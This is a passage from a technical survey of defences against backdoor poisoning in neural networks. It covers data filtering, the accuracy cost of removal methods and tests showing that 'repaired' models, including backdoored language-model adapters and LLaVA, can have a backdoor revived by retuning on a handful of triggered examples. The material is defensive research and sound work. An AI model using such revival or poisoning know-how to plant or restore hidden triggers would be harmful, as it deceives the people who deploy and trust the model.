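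A natural precaution is to filter the images before fine-tuning. Keeping a few poisoned images is worse than discarding many clean ones, so a filter should keep only the images it rates as safest. People are fairly good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels, but they do little better than chance against clean-label poisoning. If someone finds a triggered image with a wrong label, correcting the label may be better than deleting the image, because training on the corrected image teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

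Automatic filters look for various signs of poisoning. *FLARE* (2024) groups them into four kinds, which rely on:

- poisoned examples forming a separate group among the model's features;
- the model learning poisoned examples earlier than others;
- the trigger dominating the rest of the image;
- the model's answer changing unusually little, or unusually much, when someone alters the image.

Filters that rely on triggered and clean images forming separate groups are likely to work poorly at low poisoning rates, where the features of the two mix. Plain fine-tuning also does worst at these rates. Zeng and colleagues found that five existing filters often selected sets with more poisoned images than a random sample would contain.

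Their own filter, Meta-Sift, assumes that a model trained only on clean examples should do badly on poisoned ones. It tries to split the data so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. A small network gives each example a weight for how likely it is to belong to the training part. The filter repeats this with several models and randomly altered copies of the images, averages the weights, and keeps the examples with the highest average weights in each class.

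In all 12 attacks tested on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift chose a set of 1,000 images that contained no poisoned ones. On the traffic-sign data, the attack success rate after I-BAU was 4.5% to 10.7% across five attacks when I-BAU used sets chosen by Meta-Sift, compared with 93% to 99% when it used random samples from the same poisoned data.

Meta-Sift needs most examples in every class to be clean, and it becomes less precise as the defender selects more examples. Zeng and colleagues recommend using it to select up to about 5% of a dataset. For CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, which is enough for FST or D3, but super-fine-tuning began to fail when it had only 5,000.

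## What removal costs in accuracy

Researchers who invent a removal method usually also choose the attacks, network and settings for testing it, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. Two projects allow fairer comparisons. Wu and colleagues maintain BackdoorBench, which provides shared code and ready-made backdoored models, and have tested 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. For their survey, Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

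The two projects found very different losses in accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested defences on a small residual network, and most left its accuracy nearly unchanged. Abad and colleagues found that two well-known repairs lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 12 and 40 percentage points, even when the model had no backdoor, and that both made ImageNet-1K models useless.

### Five attacks on one network

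Wei, Liu and Zha compared their method, D3, with older methods on models from BackdoorBench, using the benchmark's recommended settings for each. The dataset was CIFAR-10, the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data, and the defender had 5% of it as a clean set. The table averages their results over the BadNets, Blended, WaNet, LF and Input-Aware attacks.

| Method | Kind of repair | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
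|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.0 | 96.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | 92.3 | 39.0 |
| FT-SAM | Clean fine-tuning | 92.8 | 4.7 |
| D3 | Clean fine-tuning | 92.3 | 0.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | Trigger-based unlearning | 91.7 | 22.2 |
| I-BAU | Adversarial unlearning | 87.8 | 25.8 |
| SAU | Adversarial unlearning | 90.1 | 1.0 |

Plain fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on average, but it left much of the backdoor in place. Only the two adversarial methods lost more than one point of accuracy. I-BAU lost four points and still left a higher attack success rate (ASR) than Neural Cleanse, so a method that loses more accuracy doesn't necessarily remove more of the backdoor.

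Neural Cleanse appears to reduce accuracy only slightly, partly because it sometimes leaves the model unchanged. The Blended model had an accuracy of 93.47% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.92% both before and after the repair. Most likely, no label stood out in the search, so the method had no trigger to unlearn. An average that includes unchanged models understates how much accuracy falls when the method does change a model.

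Accuracy can also rise after a repair if the attack had damaged the model. SIG, a clean-label attack left out of the averages above, reduced accuracy to 84.5%, from about 93.7% for a clean model of the same design. Plain fine-tuning raised it to 90.8%. A clean-label attack that poisons 10% of a dataset with ten equal classes has to put the trigger on every image of the target class. The training data then contains no ordinary examples of that class, which would explain a loss of about nine points. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with another clean-label attack. The backdoored model correctly classified 92% of the defender's clean images at a 10% poisoning rate and 99% at 5%.

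### Other datasets and networks

The ranking of repairs changes with the dataset and the network. Zhu and colleagues, who developed FT-SAM, tested several repairs with the same poisoning rate and proportion of clean data. VGG19 is an older and larger network design than ResNet-18. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR, in percent, averaged over ten attacks for CIFAR-10 and eight for the other datasets.

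| Dataset and network | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 87.9 / 87.4 | 89.6 / 16.4 | 88.3 / 64.4 | 86.5 / 5.8 | 89.2 / 2.8 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 97.4 / 97.7 | 98.1 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 0.8 | 93.7 / 6.4 | 97.0 / 0.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 51.0 / 81.7 | 51.6 / 52.2 | 49.2 / 16.4 | 46.1 / 63.7 | 50.7 / 1.5 |

On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, Neural Cleanse had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the four repairs because it left six of the ten models unchanged. On GTSRB it changed all eight models and removed nearly every backdoor, but accuracy fell by 4.6 points on average and by almost ten points for the Blended model. I-BAU worked well on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but on Tiny ImageNet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest ASR of the four.

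FT-SAM did best overall in these tests, which its inventors ran, but other groups have found it less reliable. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) also tested it on GTSRB with a ResNet-18 network, 10% poisoning and a 5% clean set. Its average ASR there was 34.1%, and the BadNets backdoor still had an ASR of 100%, compared with the 0.2% that Zhu and colleagues had measured.

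Abad and colleagues tested I-BAU and neural attention distillation (NAD) under conditions further from the usual ones. They did not test plain fine-tuning, and they used Neural Cleanse only to detect backdoors. NAD fine-tunes a model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. On MNIST, it kept accuracy between 92% and 99% and reduced the attack success rate to between 10% and 18%.

On CIFAR-100, the unrepaired backdoored models averaged about 75% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 74%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, models repaired with NAD had 61.8% accuracy and an ASR of 20.5%, while those repaired with I-BAU had 38.6% accuracy and an ASR of 25.9%. On ImageNet-1K, accuracy fell to 1.7% with I-BAU and to 0.1% with NAD, which is the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

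Results also depended on network design. Vision transformers were the most accurate models on CIFAR-100 before repair, at about 91%, but many defences did worst on them. Most of these defences had been developed on convolutional networks such as ResNet and VGG.

These results probably exaggerate how much accuracy a skilled defender would lose. Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each method's published code, and they say this probably made several methods look worse than they are. A defender whose ImageNet model fell to 0.1% accuracy would notice and try other settings. But the results show that a method's defaults may not suit a new dataset. This matters because about 73% of the defences in the survey were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K.

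Object detectors show the same trade-off as image classifiers. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) gave the defender about 5% of the training data, or 500 images for one dataset and 100 for the other. The best of four standard repairs, including plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM, left attack success rates of 94.5% and 65.3%. Training against perturbations reduced these to 16.3% and 3.7%, but lowered the model's detection score by up to a tenth of its original value.

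### Why some repairs cost more

Removal lowers accuracy more when the clean set is small, because the repaired model can overfit it. A model repaired with Zeng and colleagues' I-BAU, for example, lost nearly seven more points of accuracy with 100 clean images than with 5,000. Wei, Liu and Zha also found that D3's accuracy fell as the clean set shrank from 10% to 1% of the training data. D3 deliberately moves the weights a long way, so it depends on the clean images to preserve ordinary performance.

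In the extreme one-shot setting, the defender normally has one clean image per class. Wizwand's *Backdoor Removal on CIFAR-10 one-shot*, an online collection of benchmark results, lists a BadNets model that starts with 87.8% accuracy. Adversarial weight masking reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 9.0% and accuracy to 76.5%. ANP, which removes neurons, left an ASR of 32.8% and an accuracy of 60.4%.

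When the clean set differs from the original data, the model adapts to the wrong kind of image and loses accuracy. In a test by Wei, Yang and colleagues, shrunken ImageNet pictures lowered accuracy by 12 points more than held-out CIFAR-10 images did. The images don't have to be real, though. Wei, Liu and Zha repaired three CIFAR-10 models with 2,500 images from a generator that imitates CIFAR-10. Accuracy was less than half a point lower than with real training images, and the ASR stayed below 1.2%. Generated images did far worse in the Tiny ImageNet repair that ended at 15.4% accuracy, so how closely the images match the original data seems to matter more than whether they are real.

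Stronger settings also cause larger accuracy losses. When Sha and colleagues increased the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3, their method worked with less data but reduced accuracy by almost four points. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that giving a large weight to imitating the fine-tuned copy in NAD severely reduced accuracy, while a small weight left the Blended backdoor in place.

Training against perturbations also lowers accuracy, because the model learns to ignore changes that may carry useful information. *Robust Backdoor Removal* provides a second comparison on CIFAR-10, with six attacks. SAU reduced average accuracy from 93.7% to 90.0% and FT-SAM reduced it to 92.9%. Both brought the attack success rate down to about 2% or less.

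Removal reduces accuracy most when the backdoor and the ordinary task use the same features. For example, BI-BAU lost 17.6 points of accuracy against attacks designed to blend the two. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that NAD could reduce the attack success rate (ASR) of simple triggers to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger resembles features of the target class, some defences reached a low ASR only by reducing accuracy below 10%. Trap and Replace, which works during training, achieved one of the better compromises, with an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%.

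### Visible and invisible failures

One of the worst results in *Robust Backdoor Removal* comes from TSBD, which zeroes the weights that change most when a model unlearns clean data. The test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor and a 10% poisoning rate, and the defender had 5% of the training data. TSBD reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 29.2%, while the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 100% to 91.4%. Lin and colleagues, who invented TSBD, had measured 90.7% accuracy and an ASR of 1.4% against the same attack on the same dataset. In the *Robust Backdoor Removal* test, TSBD may have zeroed weights needed for the ordinary task and missed those used by the backdoor.

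*InstantForget* (2026) reports a similar failure with RNP, a pruning method from BackdoorBench. Accuracy fell to about 10%, and the BadNets ASR stayed at 100%. On a dataset with ten equal classes, a model that gave every image the target label would get the same scores.

A defender is likely to notice failures like these because accuracy drops. *Robust Backdoor Removal* reports a less visible failure on the BadNets model with FST, which resets the final layer and turns it away from its old direction. Accuracy stayed at 93.5%, close to the original 93.8%, but the ASR was still 100%. A defender who judged the repair by accuracy would have preferred this model to one that had lost two points of accuracy but no longer had the backdoor.

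### Repairing a model that had no backdoor

A defender may repair a suspect model that never had a backdoor, in which case any loss of accuracy brings no benefit. Abad and colleagues tested this case. The table gives the average accuracy of these models, in percent.

| Dataset | No repair | After NAD | After I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.9 | 68.3 | 39.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | 69.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

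On CIFAR-100, models had almost the same accuracy after I-BAU whether or not they had a backdoor beforehand (39.6% without one, 38 to 40% with one). Most of the loss therefore came from the repair procedure and not from removing the backdoor, so the accuracy a repair loses on clean models is worth measuring separately. Most papers in the survey do not discuss this loss, although more have done so in recent years.

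A method that first checks for a suspicious label can avoid losing accuracy on clean models by leaving them alone, but this depends on the threshold the defender sets. The method in *Robust Backdoor Removal* calculates the smallest change to the model's internal features needed to reach each label. It flags a label if that change is more than a set number of standard deviations below average. The threshold was −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet. In a Tiny ImageNet model without a backdoor, the most suspicious label scored −2.45, so a defender using the CIFAR-10 threshold would have repaired a clean model. A label is more likely to look unusual by chance among Tiny ImageNet's 200 labels than among CIFAR-10's ten.

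### How to read a small loss

Accuracy on a test set is an estimate, so small differences can arise by chance. If a model is correct on a proportion p of n test images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0026$$

The standard error of a measured accuracy of 93% on 10,000 images is about 0.26 percentage points. If two models had independent errors, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be about 0.36 points, so a loss of less than 0.7 points could easily be chance.

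A repaired model usually makes many of the same mistakes as the original, which makes the comparison more precise. Let b be the number of test images that only the original model classifies correctly, and c the number that only the repaired model does. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{\sqrt{\,b + c - (b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

Suppose removing a backdoor lowers accuracy on 10,000 clean test images from 93.0% to 92.7%, a net loss of 30 images. If the repaired model gets 130 images wrong that the original got right, and 100 right that the original got wrong, the standard error is 0.15 points, half the size of the loss. If those counts are 330 and 300, the standard error is 0.25 points, and the same loss could well be chance. A defender can get the counts by running both models on the same images, but can't calculate them from the accuracies alone.

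These formulas cover only the variation from the choice of test images. Repeating the same repair may also produce a different model. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times on a CIFAR-100 model with a BadNets backdoor. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A single run can therefore give a fair estimate of the accuracy loss but a misleading estimate of the drop in ASR.

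Overall accuracy can also stay almost the same when accuracy on one class falls sharply. The target class is at particular risk because many repairs train the model away from the target label. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a clean ResNet-18 has an accuracy of about 58%. If a repaired model could no longer recognise a target class of average difficulty, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.29 points (58/200), which is less than the standard error of about 0.5 points.

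Checking each class separately would reveal such a loss, but detecting small losses requires more test images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 points at 93% accuracy. Tiny ImageNet has only 50 per class, so the standard error for a class of average difficulty is about 7 points. There is little published evidence on how losses spread across classes. *InstantForget* reports accuracy on the target class for its own method, but notes that BackdoorBench's logs contain only overall accuracy.

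### Choosing settings without seeing the ASR

Most repairs have a setting that controls how strongly they change the model. Researchers can try several values and report the one with the best combination of accuracy and ASR. A real defender can't measure the ASR, so results chosen this way show what a method could achieve with information the defender lacks.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 models on clean data with an added penalty for large weights, minimising

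$$L(\theta) + \gamma\,\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

A larger γ shrinks the weights more. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in percent.

| γ | Blended | LF | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.4 / 97.7 | 93.0 / 99.1 | 94.0 / 98.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.8 / 74.1 | 92.4 / 85.4 | 94.0 / 10.6 |
| 0.005 | 91.8 / 7.7 | 91.8 / 33.1 | 93.7 / 10.8 |
| 0.01 | 89.1 / 1.2 | 90.5 / 13.6 | 92.1 / 11.1 |

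A researcher who could see both accuracy and how much of the backdoor remained might choose 0.005 for Blended, 0.01 for LF and 0.001 for Input-Aware. A defender who saw only accuracy would choose 0.001 every time and leave the Blended and LF backdoors mostly intact. Choosing the largest value, 0.05, to be safe would be no better, because the Blended model's accuracy at that value was 28.4%.

The defender can instead decide in advance how much accuracy to give up, then use the strongest repair within that budget. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) tested defences on ImageNet-1K this way, allowing at most a 2% loss of accuracy. With fine-tuning, the ASR fell roughly in proportion to the accuracy loss allowed. In the table above, a defender with a two-point budget would choose 0.005 for Blended and LF, leaving ASRs of 7.7% and 33.1%, and 0.01 for Input-Aware. This is a fairer estimate of what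 the method can do, but the defender can't tell from the budget which backdoors have survived.

Settings also differ between datasets and networks. FT-SAM temporarily disturbs the weights during training, and Zhu and colleagues limited the disturbance to 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet on the same network. At low poisoning rates, adjusting the limit between 2 and 10 often gave them better results. A defender doesn't know the poisoning rate and so can't use it to choose the limit. Researchers sometimes tune competing methods too. Zhu and colleagues doubled ANP's recommended pruning threshold after finding that the original value failed to remove backdoors. They could detect this failure only because they had the triggers.

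### Computing time

Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% of papers report how long a defence takes. Their 2,798 completed runs, which included methods that train a model from scratch, took more than 170 days of computing, an average of about an hour and a half each. Three methods did not finish within ten hours in some tests, and some runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. Some defences took longer on models without a backdoor.

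Clean fine-tuning usually takes less compute than other repairs. D3 adds only a distance calculation to each training step, and Wei, Liu and Zha found D3 faster than most of the other repairs they tested. FT-SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the work. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU also have to search for triggers or perturbations.

If the defender has enough clean data, the main alternative is to train a new model on it. In *InstantForget*'s tests, this gave an average attack success rate of 2.0% and an accuracy of 96.4% on the target class.

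## Testing whether the backdoor is still there

The attack success rate (ASR) is based only on the model's top prediction, so it can be low even when the model still gives the target label a high probability. Suppose a backdoored model gives "speed limit" a probability of 99% for stop signs with the yellow square. After a repair, it gives "stop" 52% and "speed limit" 46%. The ASR is now zero, but a clean model would give "speed limit" almost no probability. A little more training, or a slightly different square, could make "speed limit" the top prediction again.

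The same number can hide other problems. The early layers may still react strongly to the trigger even though the final layer no longer turns that reaction into the target label. A pattern that nobody has tried may also still work. Researchers look for these leftovers in three ways:

| Test | What the tester needs | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Retuning | The repaired model and a few triggered examples | How quickly the ASR rises when training resumes |
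| Internal comparison | Triggered images, the original backdoored model and a clean model | How closely the repaired model's activations resemble the backdoored model's |
| Search for alternative triggers | The repaired model, ordinary images and the target label | How often a newly found pattern produces the target label |

Each test can also suggest a backdoor in a model that never had one, so the figures mean little unless the tester runs the same test on a clean model.

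### Retraining on a few triggered images

The retuning test assumes that a model relearns a partly forgotten behaviour faster than it learns a new one. Min and colleagues trained purified CIFAR-10 models for five more epochs on 1,000 images, nearly all clean. Only 5 images carried the trigger for BadNets, 1 for Blended, 10 for SSBA and 2 for the label-consistent attack, the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues. The attacker's original training had used about 2,500 images with the trigger.

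For comparison, they also retuned a clean model and models repaired by "exact purification", in which a defender who knows the true trigger adds it to a tenth of the clean images, keeps their true labels and fine-tunes the model for 20 epochs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent before and after retuning, for models with a 5% poisoning rate.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
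|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |

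These repairs look about as good as exact purification before retuning, but almost every backdoor returns afterwards. Across the study's datasets and networks, models repaired with ANP regained about 82% ASR on average, and those repaired with FST about 85%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so someone who later fine-tuned such a model on data containing a handful of poisoned images could revive the backdoor without noticing.

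The comparison with clean models makes this evidence convincing, but it is valid only when the test uses few triggered images. Min and colleagues note that 10 BadNets images instead of 5 would have significantly raised a clean CIFAR-10 model's ASR too. With enough triggered images, the test itself plants a new backdoor, so a high ASR no longer shows that an old one remained.

The number of epochs matters just as much. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) ran a retuning test with five poisoned examples on adapters, small sets of added weights that customise a language model. After one epoch, adapters repaired by all but one of the existing methods they tested had an ASR of 92% to 100%, while a new adapter on the clean base model was still at 0%. After two epochs, the new adapter had also reached 100%, so a tester who looked only then would have seen no difference between a repaired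 model and a clean one.

The choice of clean model also affects the result. An adapter first trained on harmless data reached an ASR of only 41.7% after two epochs, so it resisted the backdoor better than the untouched base model. Fu and Gao also compared the loss during the first epoch, which was 0.40 for a repaired adapter, 2.27 for a new one and 3.02 for the one with harmless training. This loss reflects how well the model already fits the poisoned examples, and it distinguishes the three adapters before their ASRs converge.

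A tester can learn more by varying the number of poisoned examples. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* used between 10 and 500 of them to test the vision-language model LLaVA. Models repaired with two older pruning methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50, while the ASR after OrthoPurify rose much more slowly. The comparison did not include a clean model, so the ASR after OrthoPurify may still rise faster than it would in a model that never had a backdoor.

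### Why repaired models slip back

Min and colleagues explain the difference between exact purification and the other repairs by looking at mixtures of the backdoored and repaired models. As in the analysis behind D3, they follow the straight line from the backdoored weights to the repaired ones, and they measure the ASR of the mixture at each point.

They also measured the ASR along the line in weight space from each repaired model to the model that exact purification had produced. The ASR stayed low all the way, so the two models lie in the same region, where the backdoor does not work, and the backdoored model lies in a different one.

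Some repaired models are closer than others to the boundary between the two regions. When the repaired weights were mixed with the backdoored weights, the ASR for most repairs rose above 20% at some point after the backdoored share passed half. After exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored share passed 80%. Retuning moves the weights a short distance, which is enough to push a model near the boundary back across it.

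This agrees with the reasoning behind D3. But a straight line shows little of a space with millions of dimensions, and retuning may not follow it. Moving the final layer far from its original weights doesn't seem to be enough either, since the backdoors still came back after FST.

Min and colleagues turned their explanation into a repair called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). The defender first recovers substitute triggers with BTI-DBF and adds them to clean images with their true labels. Each training step then has three parts:

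1. Find the direction from the current weights W back to the backdoored weights W₀, which is W_d = W₀ − W.
2. Move temporarily a distance ρ in that direction, to a model in which the backdoor works better, and compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Apply that gradient to the current weights W.

In one formula, the method minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \ell\!\left(f_{W + \rho\, W_d/\lVert W_d\rVert_2}(x),\; y\right)$$

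over both clean images and images with recovered triggers. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at temporarily shifted weights, but it shifts them in whichever direction most increases the clean loss. PAM shifts them towards the backdoored model, so training has to correct the backdoor even after it has stopped showing in the current model's answers.

On CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, PAM reduced the average ASR to 2.2%, and retuning raised it only to 4.6%. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. BTI-DBF recovers triggers in the same way but lacks the temporary shift, and its average ASR after retuning was 92%, which supports the distance explanation. On Tiny ImageNet, PAM's average ASR after retuning was 7.5%, and accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%.

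Min and colleagues used a larger ρ for BadNets and the label-consistent attack than for the other two attacks. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used couldn't choose ρ this way. Min and colleagues suggest raising ρ until accuracy falls to a minimum the defender set in advance, such as 92%.

### A wider retest

Zhu, Hu and colleagues, who developed BI-BAU, repeated the retuning test in 2026 on CIFAR-10 models with ten different backdoors. Several of these backdoors share features with the ordinary task. The table gives averages over the ten attacks, and its last column shows how many had an ASR above 80% after retuning.

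| Repair | Accuracy (%) | ASR before retuning (%) | ASR after retuning (%) | Attacks above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning the true trigger | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9 | 25.5 | 68.3 | 6 |
| ANP | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 | 1 |
| RNP | 84.6 | 27.2 | 53.0 | 3 |
| SAU | 84.4 | 10.8 | 77.7 | 5 |
| PAM | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 | 1 |
| BI-BAU | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 0 |

In these fuller results, the ASR of models repaired by the four older methods exceeds 80% after retuning in 15 of 40 cases, fewer than the "most cases" described in the paper's introduction. In some of those 15, the repair had never worked. The Blended backdoor, for instance, still had an ASR of 82.6% after BTI-DBF, before retuning. Narcissus, which poisons just 0.05% of the training data, is a better example of a hidden backdoor. BTI-DBF reduced its ASR to 1.4%, and retuning brought it back to 95.4%.

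PAM did much worse here than in its developers' tests. It depends on the triggers that BTI-DBF recovers, which are poor when the backdoor and the ordinary task use the same features. Unlearning the true trigger was not always enough either. The attack success rate (ASR) of Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in a window, rose from 2.6% to 70.8%. BI-BAU failed against BadNets on a vision transformer, where retuning raised the ASR from 3.3% to 55.0%.

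The two studies also got different results for the same repair. After ANP, retuning with five BadNets images raised the ASR to 100% in the tests by Min and colleagues but only to 3.6% in those by Zhu, Hu and colleagues, although both used CIFAR-10 and the same network design. The later paper gives the share of clean images added during retuning as 0.02% of the training data, or ten images, while the earlier one used about 2%. The smaller figure may be a misprint. If it isn't, the later test was harsher, because triggered images made up a much larger part of the retuning data. The later paper reports that clean models resisted retuning under the same settings, but its detailed results omit those models, so readers can't check this for each attack.

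### Comparing activations

A tester can also look inside the repaired model without retraining it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, introduced a score for this, the backdoor existence coefficient. They calculate it in three steps:

1. In the backdoored model, find the neurons in each layer whose activations change most when the trigger is added to an image.
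2. Run triggered images through the backdoored model A, the repaired model D and a clean model C, and record the activations of those neurons. For each layer l, measure how similar D's activations are to A's, and how similar C's are to A's. Call these similarities S_DA and S_CA.
3. Rescale the result so that the backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0, and average it over the N layers.

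$$\rho_{\text{BEC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{DA} - S^{(l)}_{CA}}{S^{(l)}_{AA} - S^{(l)}_{CA}}$$

S_AA is the backdoored model's similarity to itself, which is 1. If the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.7 in some layer and the clean model's is 0.4, that layer contributes (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.5. Subtracting the clean model's similarity corrects for the fact that any two networks trained on the same task will be somewhat similar.

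Zhu, Liang and Wu found that many repaired models kept a high coefficient even though their ASR was close to zero. The coefficient was notably high for FST, perhaps because resetting the final layer blocks the backdoor's output without changing the earlier layers much. It was lower for I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU. For most attacks, models with a higher coefficient were easier to attack with a modified trigger.

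The coefficient predicts the results of the retuning test less well. Zhu, Hu and colleagues measured both, using a rescaled coefficient in which lower values still mean less similarity to the backdoored model.

| Repair | Coefficient, BadNets | ASR after retuning, BadNets (%) | Coefficient, WaNet | ASR after retuning, WaNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 0.16 | 88.6 | 0.22 | 97.7 |
| SAU | 0.17 | 96.9 | 0.18 | 96.1 |
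| ANP | 0.62 | 3.6 | 0.58 | 6.9 |
| BI-BAU | 0.15 | 3.6 | 0.18 | 12.8 |

SAU and BI-BAU have almost the same coefficients, but retuning restored the backdoor in only one of them. ANP has the highest coefficients, yet retuning did little to restore its backdoor. Some of the figures may come from separate runs of the same repair, but that is unlikely to explain such a large disagreement between the coefficients and the retuning results.

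A model can fail one test and pass the other. A network can detect a yellow square on a sign without using it to predict a speed limit, and its activations would then still resemble the backdoored model's. If a network's activations have changed, a small adjustment to its weights may still be enough to reverse the change.

The coefficient is also of little use to most defenders, because computing it requires triggered images and a clean model. It is mainly useful to researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

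### Searching for alternative triggers

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, showed that someone who has never seen the trigger can find another pattern that works. They took unrepaired backdoored image classifiers and made each one less sensitive to small random changes, which makes its adversarial examples easier for people to interpret. They then looked for patches of unusual colour in those examples. A person chose a patch, cropped it or copied its colour, and pasted the result onto other images. Some of these patches worked at least as well as the planted trigger. The same procedure did not break clean classifiers.

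Abad, Franch and colleagues asked whether such patterns still work after a repair. They begin with the network's internal features φ(x), and compute the average difference that the original trigger makes to them:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert_2}$$

Here μ_trig and μ_clean are the average features of triggered and clean images. For each test image, they then look for a small change that increases

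$$J(x) = -\ell\big(f(x),\, t\big) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x),\, d\rangle$$

The first term favours changes that produce the target label t. The second term, weighted by β, favours changes that shift the features in the same direction as the original trigger does.

They applied this search to CIFAR-10 models with BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors. One repair, BAN, fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons in the most harmful way it can find. BAN reduced the original trigger's ASR to 8–21%, but the search still reached the target label for 74–87% of images. After NAD, the figures were 7–10% for the original trigger and 63–85% for the search. Unlearning the original trigger also left many alternative triggers effective.

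The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that these repairs remove a trigger but leave the backdoor in place. If true, it would be a serious problem for every method whose success is measured with a single trigger.

### Would a clean model pass the same search?

Because clean models have adversarial examples too, a search that succeeds on a repaired model reveals a residual backdoor only if it succeeds less often on a clean one. Four studies differ in how well they checked this:

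| Study | What the search produces | Same search on clean models? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A patch that works on many images | Yes | Clean models held up, but the backdoored models were unrepaired |
| Zhu, Liang and Wu | One change to the original trigger, the same for all images | Yes | 85% success on clean models, 94% on repaired ones |
| Min and colleagues | A separate change for each triggered image | Yes, but the search avoided changes that fool a substitute for a clean model | Large effect on repaired models, little on clean ones |
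| Abad, Franch and colleagues | A separate change for each image | No | 63% to 87% success on models repaired with BAN or NAD |

Abad, Franch and colleagues tested clean models only with the original trigger, which had no more effect than chance. On backdoored models, an ordinary targeted search that ignored the direction d also succeeded for 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images with three of the four backdoors, using changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range. The searches on repaired models may have allowed larger changes, because the paper gives their limit as 32/255 in one place and 8/255 in another.

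The second term in the search, which follows the path of the original trigger, may not rule out ordinary adversarial examples as intended. The trigger moves images towards the features of the target class, and any successful attack on that class may move them in a similar direction. The paper also defines the "backdoor region" as all the features that the final layer assigns to the target label. A clean model has such a region too, since it has to recognise real members of the class.

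In the most useful comparison, Zhu, Liang and Wu kept the original trigger and searched for one small change to it that would restore its effect on all images. With full access to the model, this worked 93.9% of the time on repaired CIFAR-10 models and 85.0% on clean ones, so most of the success on CIFAR-10 reflects a weakness that clean models share. The difference between repaired and clean models was larger on Tiny ImageNet (71.0% against 39.8%) and GTSRB (67.1% against 53.3%).

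These gaps are good evidence that some repaired models are easier to fool than clean ones. They also show that the raw figures can be misleading. If one shared change fools a clean CIFAR-10 model 85% of the time, changes made separately for each image would probably fool it at least as often under similar limits. The 63% to 87% that Abad, Franch and colleagues found after repair could therefore be no higher than a clean model's rate.

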